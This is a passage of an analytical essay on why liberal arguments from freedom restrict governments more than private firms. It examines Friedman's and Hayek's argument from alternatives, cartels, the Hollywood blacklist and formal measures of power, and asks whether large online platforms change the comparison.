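# Why freedom-based arguments constrain governments but not companies, and whether large platforms change that

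## The question and the terms it uses

Political liberalism is a family of views that give individual freedom special weight in politics. Liberals range from social democrats to free-market libertarians, and they generally agree that a government needs strict limits. It should not, for instance, ban books or tell people how to worship. Many of them would limit private companies far less. A firm may refuse to sell a book, close a customer's account or forbid its staff to talk politics at work, and liberals who would resist the same rule from a government often think it needs no remedy. Philosophers have long disputed whether a concern for freedom can justify this difference. Some online platforms now set rules for billions of users, more people than live under any government, which makes the difference harder to take for granted.

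### One pamphlet, two refusals

A writer prints a pamphlet against conscription. In one case, the government bans it, and any bookseller who stocks it faces a fine or prison. In the other, the government does nothing, but the owner of the local bookshop dislikes the pamphlet and refuses to sell it. In both cases, a reader who goes to that shop for a copy leaves without one.

Many liberals object to the ban on grounds of freedom, and not only because it leaves someone without a copy. One common account, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech*, holds that a state insults its citizens when it keeps a message from them because it dislikes the message, since it is deciding for them what they are fit to hear.

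The shop's refusal looks more innocent, partly because the owner has freedom too and partly because the reader can try the shop across the street. Grath (2010), who owned a bookshop in Michigan, gave a strong version of the first reason in *Bookseller on Censorship & Amazon's Kindle Controversy*, after Amazon had withdrawn an e-book under public pressure. Grath wrote that a government commits censorship when it threatens a seller with punishment, while a seller who turns a book away is expressing her own values, however large her business. People often confuse the two reasons, but they have different consequences. The first covers Amazon as fully as a village shop, while the second gets weaker as other shops close.

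A case similar to the bookshop's arose in New Zealand. Two chains, Paper Plus and The Warehouse, declined to stock a book that Ian Wishart had ghostwritten for the mother of the Kahui twins, two babies whose deaths had appalled the country. The independent Unity Books then did the same. Steven Price, on the *Media Law Journal* site, thought "censorship" was not really the right word. No law forbade anyone to stock the book, bookshops choose their stock every day, and readers could still buy it from Wishart's website. A columnist in the NZ Herald called the refusal a ban and likened the shopkeepers to the jailers who had barred a tabloid from the maximum-security wing of Auckland Prison that same week. The comparison fails because customers of Unity Books could go to another shop, which prisoners cannot do.

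Booksellers disagree about what counts as censorship, to judge by the trade-fair panel in Publishers Weekly's *The Line Between Speech and Censorship at Bookstores* (2017). In *The Possibility and Defensibility of Nonstate "Censorship"*, Cohen and Cohen (2022) say that anyone who intentionally suppresses another person's expression is censoring, including a journal editor who rejects a manuscript. They treat whether the censor acts wrongly as a separate question, and conclude that private parties may censor even where states may not, barring rare emergencies. The definition matters little, because the moral difference between a state's refusal and a shop's still needs a reason even if both are called censorship.

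### The same line in constitutional law

Bambrick (2025) reports in *Whose Rights?* that, traditionally, only the state and its officials have had to uphold a person's constitutional rights. Lawyers say that such rights have vertical effect, because they govern only what a government does to private individuals. Rights with horizontal effect also govern what private parties do to one another.

In the United States, the vertical rule is called the state-action doctrine: constitutional rights generally bind the government and not private parties. The name comes from the words "No State shall" in the Fourteenth Amendment, and the Supreme Court settled the amendment's scope in 1883, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The State Action Clause*. The few exceptions include the constitutional ban on slavery, which applies to private owners, and a 1946 ruling that a company that owned a whole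 town had to respect free speech there. So an American can challenge the government's ban on the pamphlet under the First Amendment but has no such claim against the bookshop.

Gardbaum (2003), in *The "Horizontal Effect" of Constitutional Rights*, names Ireland, Canada, Germany and South Africa among the countries that have adopted the "horizontal" position to some degree, extending constitutional rights to relations between private parties. Frantziou (2025), in *Horizontal by Design*, read 195 written constitutions and found that 76% of them set out obligations for their subjects as well as rights. Courts may enforce fewer of these obligations against a landlord or a shop than the texts contain. No legal rule can settle the moral question, because someone who thinks that large firms threaten freedom will regard the state-action doctrine as part of the problem.

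### What "freedom" can mean

Some of the disagreement comes from the word itself, which philosophers use in at least three ways.

Freedom as non-interference is the absence of obstacles that other people put in one's way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) gives the example of a person who is unfree to leave a house if someone locks them in, but merely unable to leave if a snowdrift blocks the door. The pamphlet ban plainly interferes, since the police will stop the sale. The shop's refusal looks like interference only when the writer tries to put copies on the shelf and the owner throws them out. The Marxist philosopher G.A. Cohen similarly argued that a lack of money is more than a personal inability because it exposes people to interference. The shopkeeper or the police will stop someone who cannot pay for a jacket and tries to carry it off.

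Freedom as a range of options depends on what a person is able to do, regardless of what removed the other options. A person kept indoors by a snowdrift has lost the same option as a person kept indoors by a lock. The government's ban and the shop's refusal therefore differ only in degree, since the shop closes one outlet among several and the government closes most of them, though seldom all. Cohen and Cohen give the example of the Comstock Act of 1873, which made it illegal to send "lascivious" material through the US mail but left people able to hand the same material to each other. Theorists disagree about how to count options, including whether all should count equally or whether valuable and varied ones should count for more.

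Freedom as non-domination is independence from anyone's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not the holder uses it. The standard example is a slave whose kind master leaves her alone. She may have plenty of options, but only as long as the master's goodwill lasts. Philip Pettit, the best-known defender of this "republican" conception, adds that interference need not make people unfree if institutions force it to track those people's own avowed interests. This seems to imply that a law citizens can contest and repeal may leave them freer than a company's rule they can do nothing about.

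### Leaving, complaining and being stuck

*Exit* means leaving a state, a firm or a service for another, or for none. The reader who buys the pamphlet across the street has used exit. People rarely leave without losing something, and the *exit cost* is whatever they lose: money, contacts, data, and the value of the option they give up. A reader who has to drive to the next town loses an afternoon, while an emigrant can lose a career and the daily company of her family.

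*Voice* is the attempt to change an organisation from within, by voting, complaint, protest or appeal. It often works together with exit. In the New Zealand case, the two chains said they had acted after widespread criticism from customers, and tens of thousands of people had joined a Facebook page calling for a boycott. The customers' complaints carried weight because they could shop elsewhere, so their freedom to leave led to the refusal. Competition makes shops attentive to their customers, who sometimes want a book kept off the shelves.

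*Reach* is the number of people whom one actor's decision affects. For Cohen and Cohen, the factors that determine how much a censor censors include reach and how effectively, in how many contexts and for how long the censor constrains people. A shop's refusal to sell a book might affect a few hundred readers, while a national ban might affect every reader in the country.

A firm has *market power* when it can worsen its terms, whether in price or in what it offers, without losing most of its customers. A bookshop has it, for example, if it can stock only books that match the owner's opinions and still keep most of its customers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) notes that pockets of market power exist even in markets that seem competitive, as when one company is the only employer in a region. A *cartel* is a set of separate firms that agree to act as one on prices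 or on whom they will deal with. Shops that each drop a book because their own customers complained are not a cartel, though the effect on a reader who has tried them all may be the same.

A *network effect* occurs when a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A messaging service is useless with only one user, while a bookshop's customers gain almost nothing from one another. Network effects matter most for *platforms*, digital services through which people meet, speak, search or trade under rules that the owner sets. They tend to concentrate digital markets in a few companies, and they make it harder to leave a platform, because a person who leaves alone leaves her contacts behind.

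The hardest of these terms is *coercion*. Broadly, it means making someone serve another's will by controlling their options. Kiener's *Coercion* defines it more narrowly as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, writers from Aquinas to the twentieth century mostly had the state's force in mind. John Stuart Mill, however, wrote of the "moral coercion of public opinion" and thought that excluding people from earning a living could be as effective as imprisoning them.

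In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick set out conditions for coercion that shaped most later discussion. Put simply, one person coerces another when he wants to stop her doing something, credibly tells her that he will make things worse for her if she does it, and she holds back partly for that reason. The pamphlet ban meets these conditions because the government threatens the bookseller with prison, and she believes the threat and takes the pamphlet off the shelf. The bookshop that declines to stock the pamphlet threatens nobody. But suppose that a chain with most of the country's book trade tells an author to cut a chapter or lose her place in all its shops. The chain uses no force, but its demand looks much like the government's. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a threat or a hard bargain that she can turn down, and part of the answer may depend on who else would sell her book.

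### Why a state might be different

There are four obvious grounds for putting stricter limits on a state than on a firm.

One difference between states and companies is force. A state, unlike a shop, can fine and imprison people who disobey it. Locke thought sovereigns were more dangerous oppressors than private individuals because they can organise violence. Another difference is reach. A law applies to millions of people at once, so a mistake or an abuse does damage on the same scale.

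Another reason given for placing special limits on state power is that people cannot easily escape it, whereas they can usually switch from one firm to another. This is the argument from alternatives. Milton Friedman and Friedrich Hayek, two of the best-known twentieth-century defenders of free markets, made influential versions of it.

States and bookshops also differ in authority. A state claims a right to obedience as well as penalizing disobedience, and it acts in the name of all its citizens, including those who wrote the pamphlet and those who wanted to read it. When the bookshop owner refuses the pamphlet, she claims no such right and acts only for herself. If the argument for treating them differently rests on authority, it doesn't depend on how many other bookshops there are.

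A national government normally meets all four descriptions and a corner bookshop meets none, so we need less ordinary cases to show which ground matters. Imagine a small country with an open border and a welcoming neighbour that shares its language. Its citizens can leave fairly easily, but its police still use force and its parliament still claims authority. A platform with billions of users has no police and claims no right to rule, but its decisions reach more people than any law, and a user who leaves may lose touch with most of the people she knows. If alternatives are what matter, the small country needs looser limits than liberals usually demand of a state, and the platform may need tighter ones than they usually demand of a firm.

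This report examines the argument from alternatives and uses the other three grounds to test it. The argument is unusually open to evidence because its implications depend on how much people lose when they leave a state or a platform.

Several rival positions don't use it or rely on it less. The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard, in a chapter that the Mises Institute reprints as *F.A. Hayek and the Concept of Coercion*, limits coercion to physical violence and the threat of it, so a firm that merely refuses to deal with someone never coerces them, even if it has no competitors. Those who follow G.A. Cohen count the enforcement of property as interference, so on their view firms limit freedom in competitive markets too. Republicans in Pettit's sense object to unchecked power anywhere, including in government, marriage and the workplace. Cohen and Cohen defend an owner's right to exclude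 with almost no exceptions other than emergencies, and they discuss alternatives mainly to answer critics of that right. The legal philosopher Matthew Kramer argues that the companies that run the large social media platforms control a public forum and must be as neutral between speakers as a state must be.

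## The argument from alternatives, and why it singles out the state

David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, a libertarian book written mostly between 1967 and 1973, opens with a joke by the comedian Lenny Bruce that contains most of the argument. In the joke, a customer who gets rude with a clerk at Gimbels, a New York department store, can walk out. The worst the store's president can do is bar him, and then he can go to Macy's. Communism, Bruce said, "is like one big phone company". Anyone who gets too rude with the phone company ends up talking into a paper cup on a thread, because there is no other company to go to.

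In the terms used by its two main defenders, Friedrich Hayek and David Friedman's father Milton, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A person is free to the extent that other people do not coerce her.
2. Someone who controls a thing she wants can use it to coerce her only if she cannot get that thing, or a good enough substitute, from anyone else.
3. In a competitive market she usually can, because other sellers want her custom and other employers want her work.
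4. She usually cannot turn from her state to another one, because its rules bind everyone in its territory and few people can easily move abroad.
5. So the power of a state threatens freedom in a way that the power of a firm usually does not, and it needs special limits.

The claims about markets and states are factual claims about what is usually true. If a firm has no competitors, the argument gives no reason to treat it more gently than a government. Bruce's own example shows this, since the American phone company of his day was a private monopoly in most of the country.

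### Other sellers, other employers

Milton Friedman made the argument in a 1961 magazine article, *Capitalism and Freedom* (reprinted in 1981), and repeated most of it in his 1962 book of the same name. He starts from an imaginary economy of self-sufficient households, each on its own island. Because each household can go on making everything for itself, two households trade only if both expect to gain, and neither can force terms on the other.

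Hardly anyone in a modern economy could go back to making everything at home, so Friedman argues that the protection comes from having many people to trade with. Other sellers protect the customer from any one seller, other customers protect the seller, and other employers protect the worker. If an employer tells his staff to attend his church, a worker who can earn the same wage elsewhere leaves, and the employer loses her labour and gains nothing. He can foresee this, so he probably never makes the demand, which also benefits colleagues who would not have left.

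Friedman gives an example from the 1950s, when congressional investigators pursued government employees over suspected Communist ties. He thought the chance of a job outside government protected these people, though he admits the protection was incomplete because many private employers also shunned them. A disproportionate number seem to have found a living in small business, trade and farming, where buyers know least about who made the goods. Someone buying bread, for example, doesn't know whether a Communist grew the wheat. Friedman requires only that the penalty for holding an unpopular opinion be tolerable.

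Friedman applies the same reasoning to governments and finds differences of degree. Someone who dislikes her town's schools or zoning can move to another town, and that possibility restrains the town even if few people leave. She can also move to another American state. If she dislikes what the federal government does, she has "few alternatives in this world of jealous nations". Friedman concludes that government power should be as local as possible, held by the county rather than the state and by the state rather than the federal government. His version of the argument is therefore aimed mainly at national governments, since a town surrounded by other towns is in some ways more like a shop whose customers can go elsewhere.

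Citizens can vote and a shop's customers cannot, but Friedman thinks the customers have more choice. A voter on the losing side must submit to what the majority wants, whereas in a market each man can choose the colour of his tie and get it, whatever the majority prefers. He allows that some things, such as national defence, have to be the same for everyone, and that politics must settle these. His argument works well for ties but less well for a private service whose owner sets one rule for all its users. A user who dislikes the rule and cannot go elsewhere is in the position of an outvoted citizen, except that she may not have had a vote.

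Whether people can use an alternative also depends on money. A worker with ten possible employers but no savings may be unable to survive a month between jobs. Friedman proposed a negative income tax, meaning cash payments from the state to people with low incomes. *Milton Friedman on Freedom and the Negative Income Tax* holds that his case for freedom should have led him to give this policy absolute priority, because a substantial basic income increases effective economic freedom as he himself understood it. If that is right, making sure people have usable alternatives may require more from the state than keeping markets open.

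Friedman holds that an exchange is truly voluntary "only when nearly equivalent alternatives exist". Monopoly doesn't meet this condition, but he wasn't very worried that it would be common. Drawing on work by the economists G. Warren Nutter and George Stigler, he estimated that government ran or supervised about a quarter of the American economy in 1939, and that monopolies made up between 15 and 25 per cent of the rest. His claim that customers usually have somewhere else to go therefore rested on figures more than twenty years old when he published them. They concerned railways, steel and car makers, and we can't learn much from them about services with strong network effects.

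### Dispersed power as a check on the state

Friedman's other argument is that private economic power can check the power of government. He suspects that political power comes in something like a fixed total. A country can hardly have more than one outstanding leader, and when the central government gains power, local governments generally lose it. Economic power is not fixed in this way, since a country can gain another millionaire without losing one. Many people can therefore hold economic power at once, and if they are outside the government, they can limit what it does. Friedman says that he is speculating in an area where he has little competence and that he does not know how to state the point precisely.

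He illustrates it with a dissident. A capitalist society lets people campaign for socialism, so he asks how a socialist society could let people campaign for capitalism, supposing its leaders sincerely want to. The campaigner first needs an income, and every job is a government job. Even if the government promises not to sack people for their opinions, he still needs money for meetings and leaflets. The rich in such a society are mostly high officials, who are unlikely to pay for a campaign against their own system, and he needs money to persuade thousands of supporters before he can collect small sums from them. The government could set up a fund for subversives, but the fund would soon run out if it paid everyone who applied, and otherwise an official would have to choose who deserved support.

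Even with money, the campaigner for capitalism in a socialist country still has to buy paper from a government mill, have a government press print his work, send it through a government post office and hire a hall from a government agency, and any of them can stop him. The campaigner for socialism in a capitalist country needs to convince only a few rich patrons, as Marx did with Engels, or a publisher who thinks the book will sell. The paper merchant will supply the Communist *Daily Worker* as readily as the *Wall Street Journal*. Friedman claims only that socialists who value freedom have not worked out the institutions it would need under socialism, not that it is impossible there.

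The paper merchant is harmless partly because there are other merchants. But Friedman also stresses that the merchant neither knows nor cares what the customer will print, which is a separate protection. A dissident could buy paper from a single merchant who never looked at his manuscript, but not from ten who all read it and hated it. The argument from alternatives officially relies on the number of sellers, but its best example relies just as much on their indifference. That matters for any business that can see what its customers are saying.

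Friedman also gives a real example of a single supplier. He says the BBC, then Britain's only broadcaster, kept Winston Churchill off the radio from 1933 until the war because his warnings about Hitler were too controversial. This overstates the case, since Churchill made a few broadcasts in those years, but when the BBC refused him, he had no other British station to try. A private company with the only transmitter could have shut him out too.

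Hayek had made a similar case for dispersal in *The Road to Serfdom* (1945). He argued that socialists think they abolish private owners' power by transferring it to society, but actually multiply it, because power that many people exercised separately now serves a single plan. In his view, splitting power up reduces the total amount of it. He thought a millionaire employer clearly had far less power over him than the smallest official who wields the coercive power of the state and decides how he may live and work. The comparison is persuasive for an official with that much discretion, but less so for a clerk who stamps passports according to fixed rules, since most people have more to lose by annoying their boss.

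Neither writer shows that economic power will stay dispersed. Friedman claims that it can be, and his hope that it will check the government depends on separate owners not acting together. He also discusses Hollywood's blacklist of suspected Communists, which came from studios acting together.

### The painter, the spring and the mine

In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek argues that we have freedom of choice because, if one person refuses us, "we can turn to another", but that when we face a monopolist "we are at his mercy". By *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he was much more lenient toward monopolists because he had a narrower account of coercion.

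On Hayek's account, one person coerces another when he makes her act for his purposes instead of her own. She still chooses, but he has arranged her options so that the one he wants is the least painful. *Hayek's Conception of Freedom, Coercion, and the Rule of Law* (*Reason Papers*, 1980) sorts his scattered qualifications into four conditions. The coercer must control the victim's circumstances so that her choice serves his ends. He must threaten harm to bring this about. What he withholds must be crucial to her existence or to what she most values. And he must aim the act at her.

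For Hayek, a monopolist coerces people only if what he withholds is crucial to them. Suppose a man badly wants a famous artist to paint his portrait, and the artist will do it only for an enormous fee. The artist is a monopolist, since nobody else can supply a portrait by him, but Hayek thinks it absurd to say that he coerces the man, who can do without the picture. Now suppose someone owns a spring in an oasis where people settled expecting to buy water at a reasonable price. Then, perhaps because another spring dried up, they find that they must do whatever the owner demands or die. Hayek calls this a clear case of coercion.

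Hayek applied the same reasoning to jobs. An employer who can take away only one opportunity among many may cause pain but cannot coerce. When unemployment is severe, however, an employer can use the threat of dismissal to make workers do things they never agreed to, and the manager in a mining town may tyrannize a man he dislikes. Hayek expected such cases to be rare in a prosperous, competitive society. In the extreme case, he thought, a state that owned everything and employed everyone would have unlimited powers of coercion.

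Hayek also says that a man who takes a miserable job at a very low wage because his family would otherwise starve is not coerced, even if only one employer will have him, so long as nobody created his predicament in order to use him. The two remarks seem to conflict but are probably consistent, because Hayek worries less about bad bargains than about one person directing another's life. A mine manager does not coerce a miner merely by paying him badly, but does if he tells the miner how to vote, knowing that the miner has no other work within reach. This leaves the poor with little protection from bad bargains, and many of Hayek's critics think it is too little.

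The spring raises a further difficulty, which Hayek addressed in a 1961 reply to the libertarian Ronald Hamowy, *Hayek's Response to Hamowy's Critique* (reprinted in 1981). He says there that to coerce someone, I must put her in a position that she thinks worse than the one she would have been in without my action. An offer to sell at a high price normally only adds an option, so it cannot be coercion. But the owner of the spring also makes an offer, and the settlers would be no better off if he did not exist, so it is unclear why his offer counts as coercion. Hayek answers that people are entitled to rely on such services in an emergency, so a refusal to supply them on ordinary terms is a harmful change in their situation. He gives a second example, the only doctor available for an urgent, life-saving operation. He admits that the exact distinction may be difficult to state, and Hamowy and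 Rothbard thought that he could not state it.

The answer depends on how badly people need the service and whether they had settled their lives around getting it on reasonable terms. Both are true of the settlers in the oasis, but they don't always occur together. Someone who built a business on one company's service before the company changed its terms has relied on it heavily, but may not need it to survive.

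Even so, Hayek's test is whether people can do without what someone controls, and it covers private owners as well as officials. The argument therefore applies to a firm as soon as its service becomes indispensable. Hayek accepted this, and suggested that a monopolist with such power should have to treat all customers alike, the same principle by which liberals restrain the state.

Hayek's threshold is much higher than Friedman's. A service with no close rival fails Friedman's test of a truly voluntary exchange, but passes Hayek's if its users could live reasonably well without it. The famous painter is one example, and many online services may be others. The two tests give more similar results if we give weight to Hayek's phrase about what a person most values. A musician whose entire audience follows her on one platform could survive without it, but she might lose what she cares about most.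 What Hayek's argument implies about platforms depends largely on how broadly we read this phrase, which he left vague.

When Hayek considers the state, he looks for alternatives inside the country, in the ways of living that the law leaves open, as well as beyond the border. He thinks a law does less harm if it is general, known in advance and the same for everyone, because people can then plan around it as they plan around the weather. Someone who knows that an act brings a fine can avoid the act. Taxes and conscription are harder to avoid, but they are at least predictable.

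This is hard to reconcile with the example of the pamphlet against conscription. A ban on such pamphlets could be general and public, and a writer could avoid punishment by writing about something else. Hayek concedes to Hamowy that general rules might still oppress a dissenting group, especially in matters of religion, and answers that such rules must also serve to prevent worse coercion. Most liberals would say the pamphlet ban fails that further requirement. But then the main objection to the ban is that it lacks a good purpose, not that the writer cannot go elsewhere.

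### Reach and alternatives in numbers

Friedman and Hayek both compare the state with firms without separating how many people a decision affects from how badly off it leaves each of them. A toy model with invented numbers illustrates the difference.

Total loss = people affected × average loss after each takes the next-best option

A person loses no more from a decision than she would lose by going elsewhere. If accepting the decision would mean a loss of *h* and going elsewhere a loss of *e*, she chooses the smaller loss. A customer who can switch shops for $2 therefore never loses more than $2, however unpleasant the first shop becomes.

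| Who decides | People affected | Loss per person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop whose customers can switch for $2 | 1,000 | at most $2 | at most $2,000 |
| A state that bans something worth $50 to each citizen | 10 million | $50 | $500 million |
| A cartel of every shop in that state, refusing to sell the same thing | 10 million | $50 | $500 million |
| A platform that users can leave for $1 | 2 billion | at most $1 | at most $2 billion |

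The argument from alternatives is most convincing in the shop's case. The cartel's case shows that the argument cannot be about the state alone, because a reader who can't get the book loses $50 whether a minister or a trade association made the decision. Anyone who still thinks the ban is worse has to appeal to the state's force or its claim to authority.

The platform's line shows that reach and alternatives are separate factors. Its users lose very little by leaving, less than the shop's customers do, yet the possible total is four times that of the ban. A decision can have a large total effect even when leaving is easy, if enough people are subject to it. The $1 is a guess, and evidence on what people lose by leaving a platform could raise it a great deal.

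The $2 billion is the most the platform could take from its users before they all left, but the $500 million is the cost of only one ban, and a state can pass many. The comparable figure for the state is the most it could take before everyone emigrated, which depends on the cost of emigrating. If that cost were $50,000 per person, the state could impose losses of up to $500 billion, 250 times the platform's maximum. On these numbers, the platform can impose larger losses than a single ban does, but the state is still special because it can do much more to each person before they leave.

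There is also serious doubt about whether the totals are meaningful. If a soft-drink company withdraws a flavour and two billion people each lose one cent's worth of pleasure, the total loss is $20 million. If a mine manager in a remote valley can impose his wishes on 200 families who would each lose $20,000 by moving away, the total is $4 million. Under the model, the soft-drink company does five times as much damage, but almost nobody would call it the greater threat to freedom.

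Friedman would probably have refused to add up the losses. Writing about Amish farmers who objected on religious grounds to compulsory old-age insurance, he remarked that the believer in freedom "has never counted noses". If so, he could not argue that the state is more dangerous than a firm because it affects so many people, and his critics could not make the same argument about a large platform. The comparison would depend on how much one person can lose, which in the table is $50 under the ban and $1 on the platform.

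But an average can hide large losses to a minority. If 99 per cent of the platform's users could leave at no loss and the other 20 million would each lose $100, the average loss would still be $1 and the total still $2 billion. Those 20 million are twice the population of the country with the ban, and each could lose twice what the ban costs a citizen. Someone who refuses to add up losses has good reason to worry about them.

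Water also matters more than a portrait, but dollar values reflect this only through what people would pay, and a poor settler can pay only what he has. The model ignores people who like the rule, and it doesn't distinguish acts that aim to control someone from acts that merely inconvenience her, which is the distinction that matters to Hayek.

### Menus and power in formal theory

Economists have recently tried to define freedom and power precisely enough to compare them. *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2026) studies rules, such as voting systems or ways of allocating school places, that turn people's preferences into an outcome. It covers only rules under which nobody gains by lying about her preferences. A person's *menu* is the set of outcomes she could bring about if her preferences were different and everyone else's stayed the same. Her freedom is her menu over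 the outcomes that matter to her, and her power over others is her menu over the outcomes that matter to them.

The definitions were developed for another subject, but they apply easily to censorship. If two shops stock the pamphlet, a reader who wants it gets a copy whatever the first owner decides. His menu of possible outcomes for her therefore has one item, and he has no power over her. If the other shop has already refused, his menu has two items, and he decides whether she gets the pamphlet. The definitions thus give an exact form to the argument's claim that a second supplier takes away the first one's power, even though he is as free as before to refuse.

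The paper also proves a link between freedom and wellbeing, assuming that for every outcome some possible taste ranks it first. Replacing one rule with another leaves nobody worse off, whatever people want, and sometimes leaves someone better off, exactly when the new rule keeps every item on everyone's menu and adds at least one to someone's. Each person always gets the best item on her menu, so adding items can't make her worse off. Removing an item would make her worse off if it was the one she wanted most.

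Because the theorem covers "whatever people turn out to want," it implies that a slave with a kind master is still exposed, and so is a reader who has never wished to buy a forbidden book. Both may be well off, but only as long as their wishes don't change. The theorem does not cover cases where one person's options grow as another's shrink, as happens when the law makes a bookseller stock the pamphlet. The formal work therefore avoids the problem of adding up losses.

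Basteck and Lojkine compare menus by counting their items when neither menu contains the other. A well-known flaw of counting is that adding a red car to a choice that already includes a blue car seems to increase freedom, even for someone who doesn't care about colour. They correct for this by counting only differences that the person could care about. But every remaining item still has the same weight, so losing water counts as much as losing a favourite drink, and the measure doesn't account for Hayek's question about what people can do without.

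The count captures something that the dollar model misses. A government that can only permit a book to everybody or ban it for everybody has two possible outcomes to choose from, whether the country has ten citizens or ten million. A minor official who decides, person by person, which of ten applicants may buy the book has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so by this count the official has far more power than the government. That seems absurd as a measure of total harm, since it ignores how many people are affected. As a measure of discretion, though, it is close to what Hayek feared in the small bureaucrat, and it helps explain why he minded general laws less.

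De Luca (2025), in *Mapping Power Relations*, instead measures power by payoffs, which is closer to the dollar model. To find one player's power over another, De Luca takes the difference between her payoff when he does everything to favour her and her payoff when he does everything to harm her. De Luca then divides this by the difference between her payoff when all the players favour her and her payoff when all of them are against her. A result of 0 means that he makes no difference to her payoff, and in simple cases 1 means that her payoff depends entirely on him.

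Suppose the pamphlet is worth $50 to a reader, and buying it at the other shop costs her $2 in time and bus fares. She gets $50 if the first shop sells it to her and $48 if it turns her away. The shop's power over her is that $2 difference divided by the $50 between the most and least she could get, or 0.04. A government that can ban the pamphlet can move her from $50 to nothing, so its power is 1.

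The figure of 0.04 depends on the other shop being willing to sell the pamphlet. In this version of the measure, everyone except the player in question acts in their own interests, so the other shop sells the pamphlet to make money, like Friedman's paper merchant. If its owner dislikes the pamphlet as much as the first owner does, both shops turn the reader away. The first shop's power over her then rises from 0.04 to 1, the same as the government's, even though the first shop hasn't changed.

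## Cartels, the exception for firms that act together

By De Luca's measure, the first bookshop's power over the reader rose from 0.04 to 1 once the second owner also disliked the pamphlet, even if the two owners had never spoken. If they had agreed to turn the pamphlet away, they would have been a cartel, and the agreement would have had the same effect as the dislike they happened to share.

Most people who use the argument from alternatives are tolerant of private firms but make an exception for cartels, and this exception follows from the argument itself. Suppose the reader's town has ten bookshops and, as before, the pamphlet is worth $50 to her and trying another shop costs her $2. If one owner refuses, she loses only the $2, because the second owner wants her money whatever the first one thinks. Now suppose the first owner persuades the other nine to promise that they will refuse too.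 The second owner still wants her money but has promised not to take it, so she loses $50, just as she would if the town had only one shop and it refused her.

Friedman wrote in his 1962 book that "free enterprise" has two meanings, which obscures this problem. In the American sense, anyone is free to start a business, so existing firms may keep newcomers out only by offering something better or cheaper. In the continental European sense, firms are free to do what they like, including fixing prices and dividing up markets. The argument from alternatives works only with the American sense.

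### Four ways to run out of shops

Cartels are one of several ways in which the reader can lose her second shop.

| What happens to the ten shops | Reader's loss | What the owners would do otherwise | What a remedy asks of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price cartel: all agree to charge $5 more | $5 | Undercut each other | Stop agreeing |
| Collective refusal: all agree not to sell the pamphlet | $50 | At least one would sell it | Stop agreeing |
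| Parallel conduct: each decides alone not to sell it | $50 | The same | Sell what they dislike |
| Dominant firm: one chain owns all ten and won't sell it | $50 | The same | Sell what it dislikes |

Liberals who make an exception for cartels usually don't extend it past the second row, for the reasons in the last two columns. A cartel adds nothing to the town. Without the agreement, the reader would have a second shop to turn to, and a court can restore that option by ordering the owners to decide separately, which leaves each of them free to refuse. A dominant chain, however, may have built shops that would not otherwise exist, and a court can help the reader only by breaking up the chain or forcing it to sell something.

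These are good reasons, but they concern the owner's freedom and the drawbacks of the remedy, not the reader's alternatives, which are equally gone in the last three rows. If the ten owners are forbidden to make an agreement and instead sell their shops to one of them, the second row becomes the fourth and the reader notices no difference. The spring in Hayek's oasis had a single owner, and Hayek called the owner's demands coercive without asking whether he had conspired with anyone. So anyone who bases the exception on alternatives alone has to extend it to any single firm that people cannot leave. They can excuse a dominant firm only by showing that people can leave it or that rivals will soon appear.

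Cases where firms act alike without any clear agreement are harder to judge. In New Zealand, three booksellers turned down the same book with no sign of an agreement. American courts require evidence of an agreement, and in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court held that a complaint describing only parallel behaviour is not enough to start an antitrust case. An owner who refused independently can change her mind and sell the pamphlet without breaking a promise, which a cartel exists to prevent. But if every owner is responding to the same outside pressure, none may dare to change her mind. The same doubt arises when several platforms remove one user within days of each other.

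### The Hollywood blacklist

In October 1947 the House Un-American Activities Committee, which was looking for Communists in the film industry, questioned ten writers, directors and producers who refused to say whether they belonged to the party. The House voted in November to cite them for contempt of Congress. Executives of studios that normally competed for talent met at the Waldorf-Astoria hotel in New York and agreed on whom they would not employ. Bunk's *The 1950s Hollywood Blacklist Was an Assault on Free Expression* recounts that they fired the five who were under contract and pledged not to rehire any of the ten until they had cleared themselves of Communism. EBSCO's *Hollywood blacklisting* adds that their announcement, known as the Waldorf Statement, rejected the employment of anyone known to be a Communist.

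By 1959 the blacklist covered about 150 people, according to the *Time* story that Friedman used, and later counts are 300 or more. Many were listed because of hearsay, and EBSCO notes that people also used the list to settle private scores.

Dalton Trumbo, one of the ten, had been among the best-paid writers in Hollywood. He went to prison for contempt and then wrote scripts under other names. In 1957 he won the Academy Award for best story for *The Brave One* under the name Robert Rich, but did not come forward to collect it. The producer, Frank King, insisted that Rich was a young man in Spain with a beard, then admitted two years later that Rich was Trumbo. King said that a company owes its stockholders the best script it can buy. *Time* reported that blacklisted writers were behind at least 15 per cent of current Hollywood films.

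Friedman told this story twice, with different objections to the blacklist. In the 1961 article, he calls it "a thoroughly unfree act that destroys freedom" and says it is intolerable to stop a man earning his living because he is a Communist, but does not mention collusion. Read literally, the passage would condemn a single studio that declined to hire Trumbo, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the article. He fixes this in the 1962 book by granting that freedom includes other people's freedom not to deal with a Communist, and objecting to the blacklist because it was "a collusive arrangement that used coercive means to prevent voluntary exchanges". In both versions, he says the blacklist failed because the market made it costly to maintain.

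In a 2016 post on the blog Econlib, the economist David Henderson objected to Friedman's verdict. He thought that the producers who refused to hire Trumbo were exercising their freedom too. He cited the book but quoted the article, so he was partly answering a claim that Friedman had already corrected. But when a reader suggested that Friedman's complaint was about collusion, Henderson replied that he and Friedman had always differed on whether collusion is an unfree act. Henderson objected to the studios' conduct only if they had broken their contracts or had acted out of fear that politicians would use the law against them.

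Corey Robin, a political theorist, thinks the Hollywood blacklist undermines the faith in dispersed power that Friedman and Hayek shared. His *Market Morals* quotes Victor Navasky's history *Naming Names*, which describes guilds, agents, lawyers, churches and studios each pursuing their own interests. Those interests were supposed to check one another, but together they produced a blacklist. If Navasky is right, the exception for agreements is too narrow, because much of the damage came from people who had agreed to nothing and acted in their own interest. In *Fear* (2004), Robin argued more generally that political repression in the United States has worked largely through employers, whom the Constitution hardly restrains.

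### How far the blacklist failed

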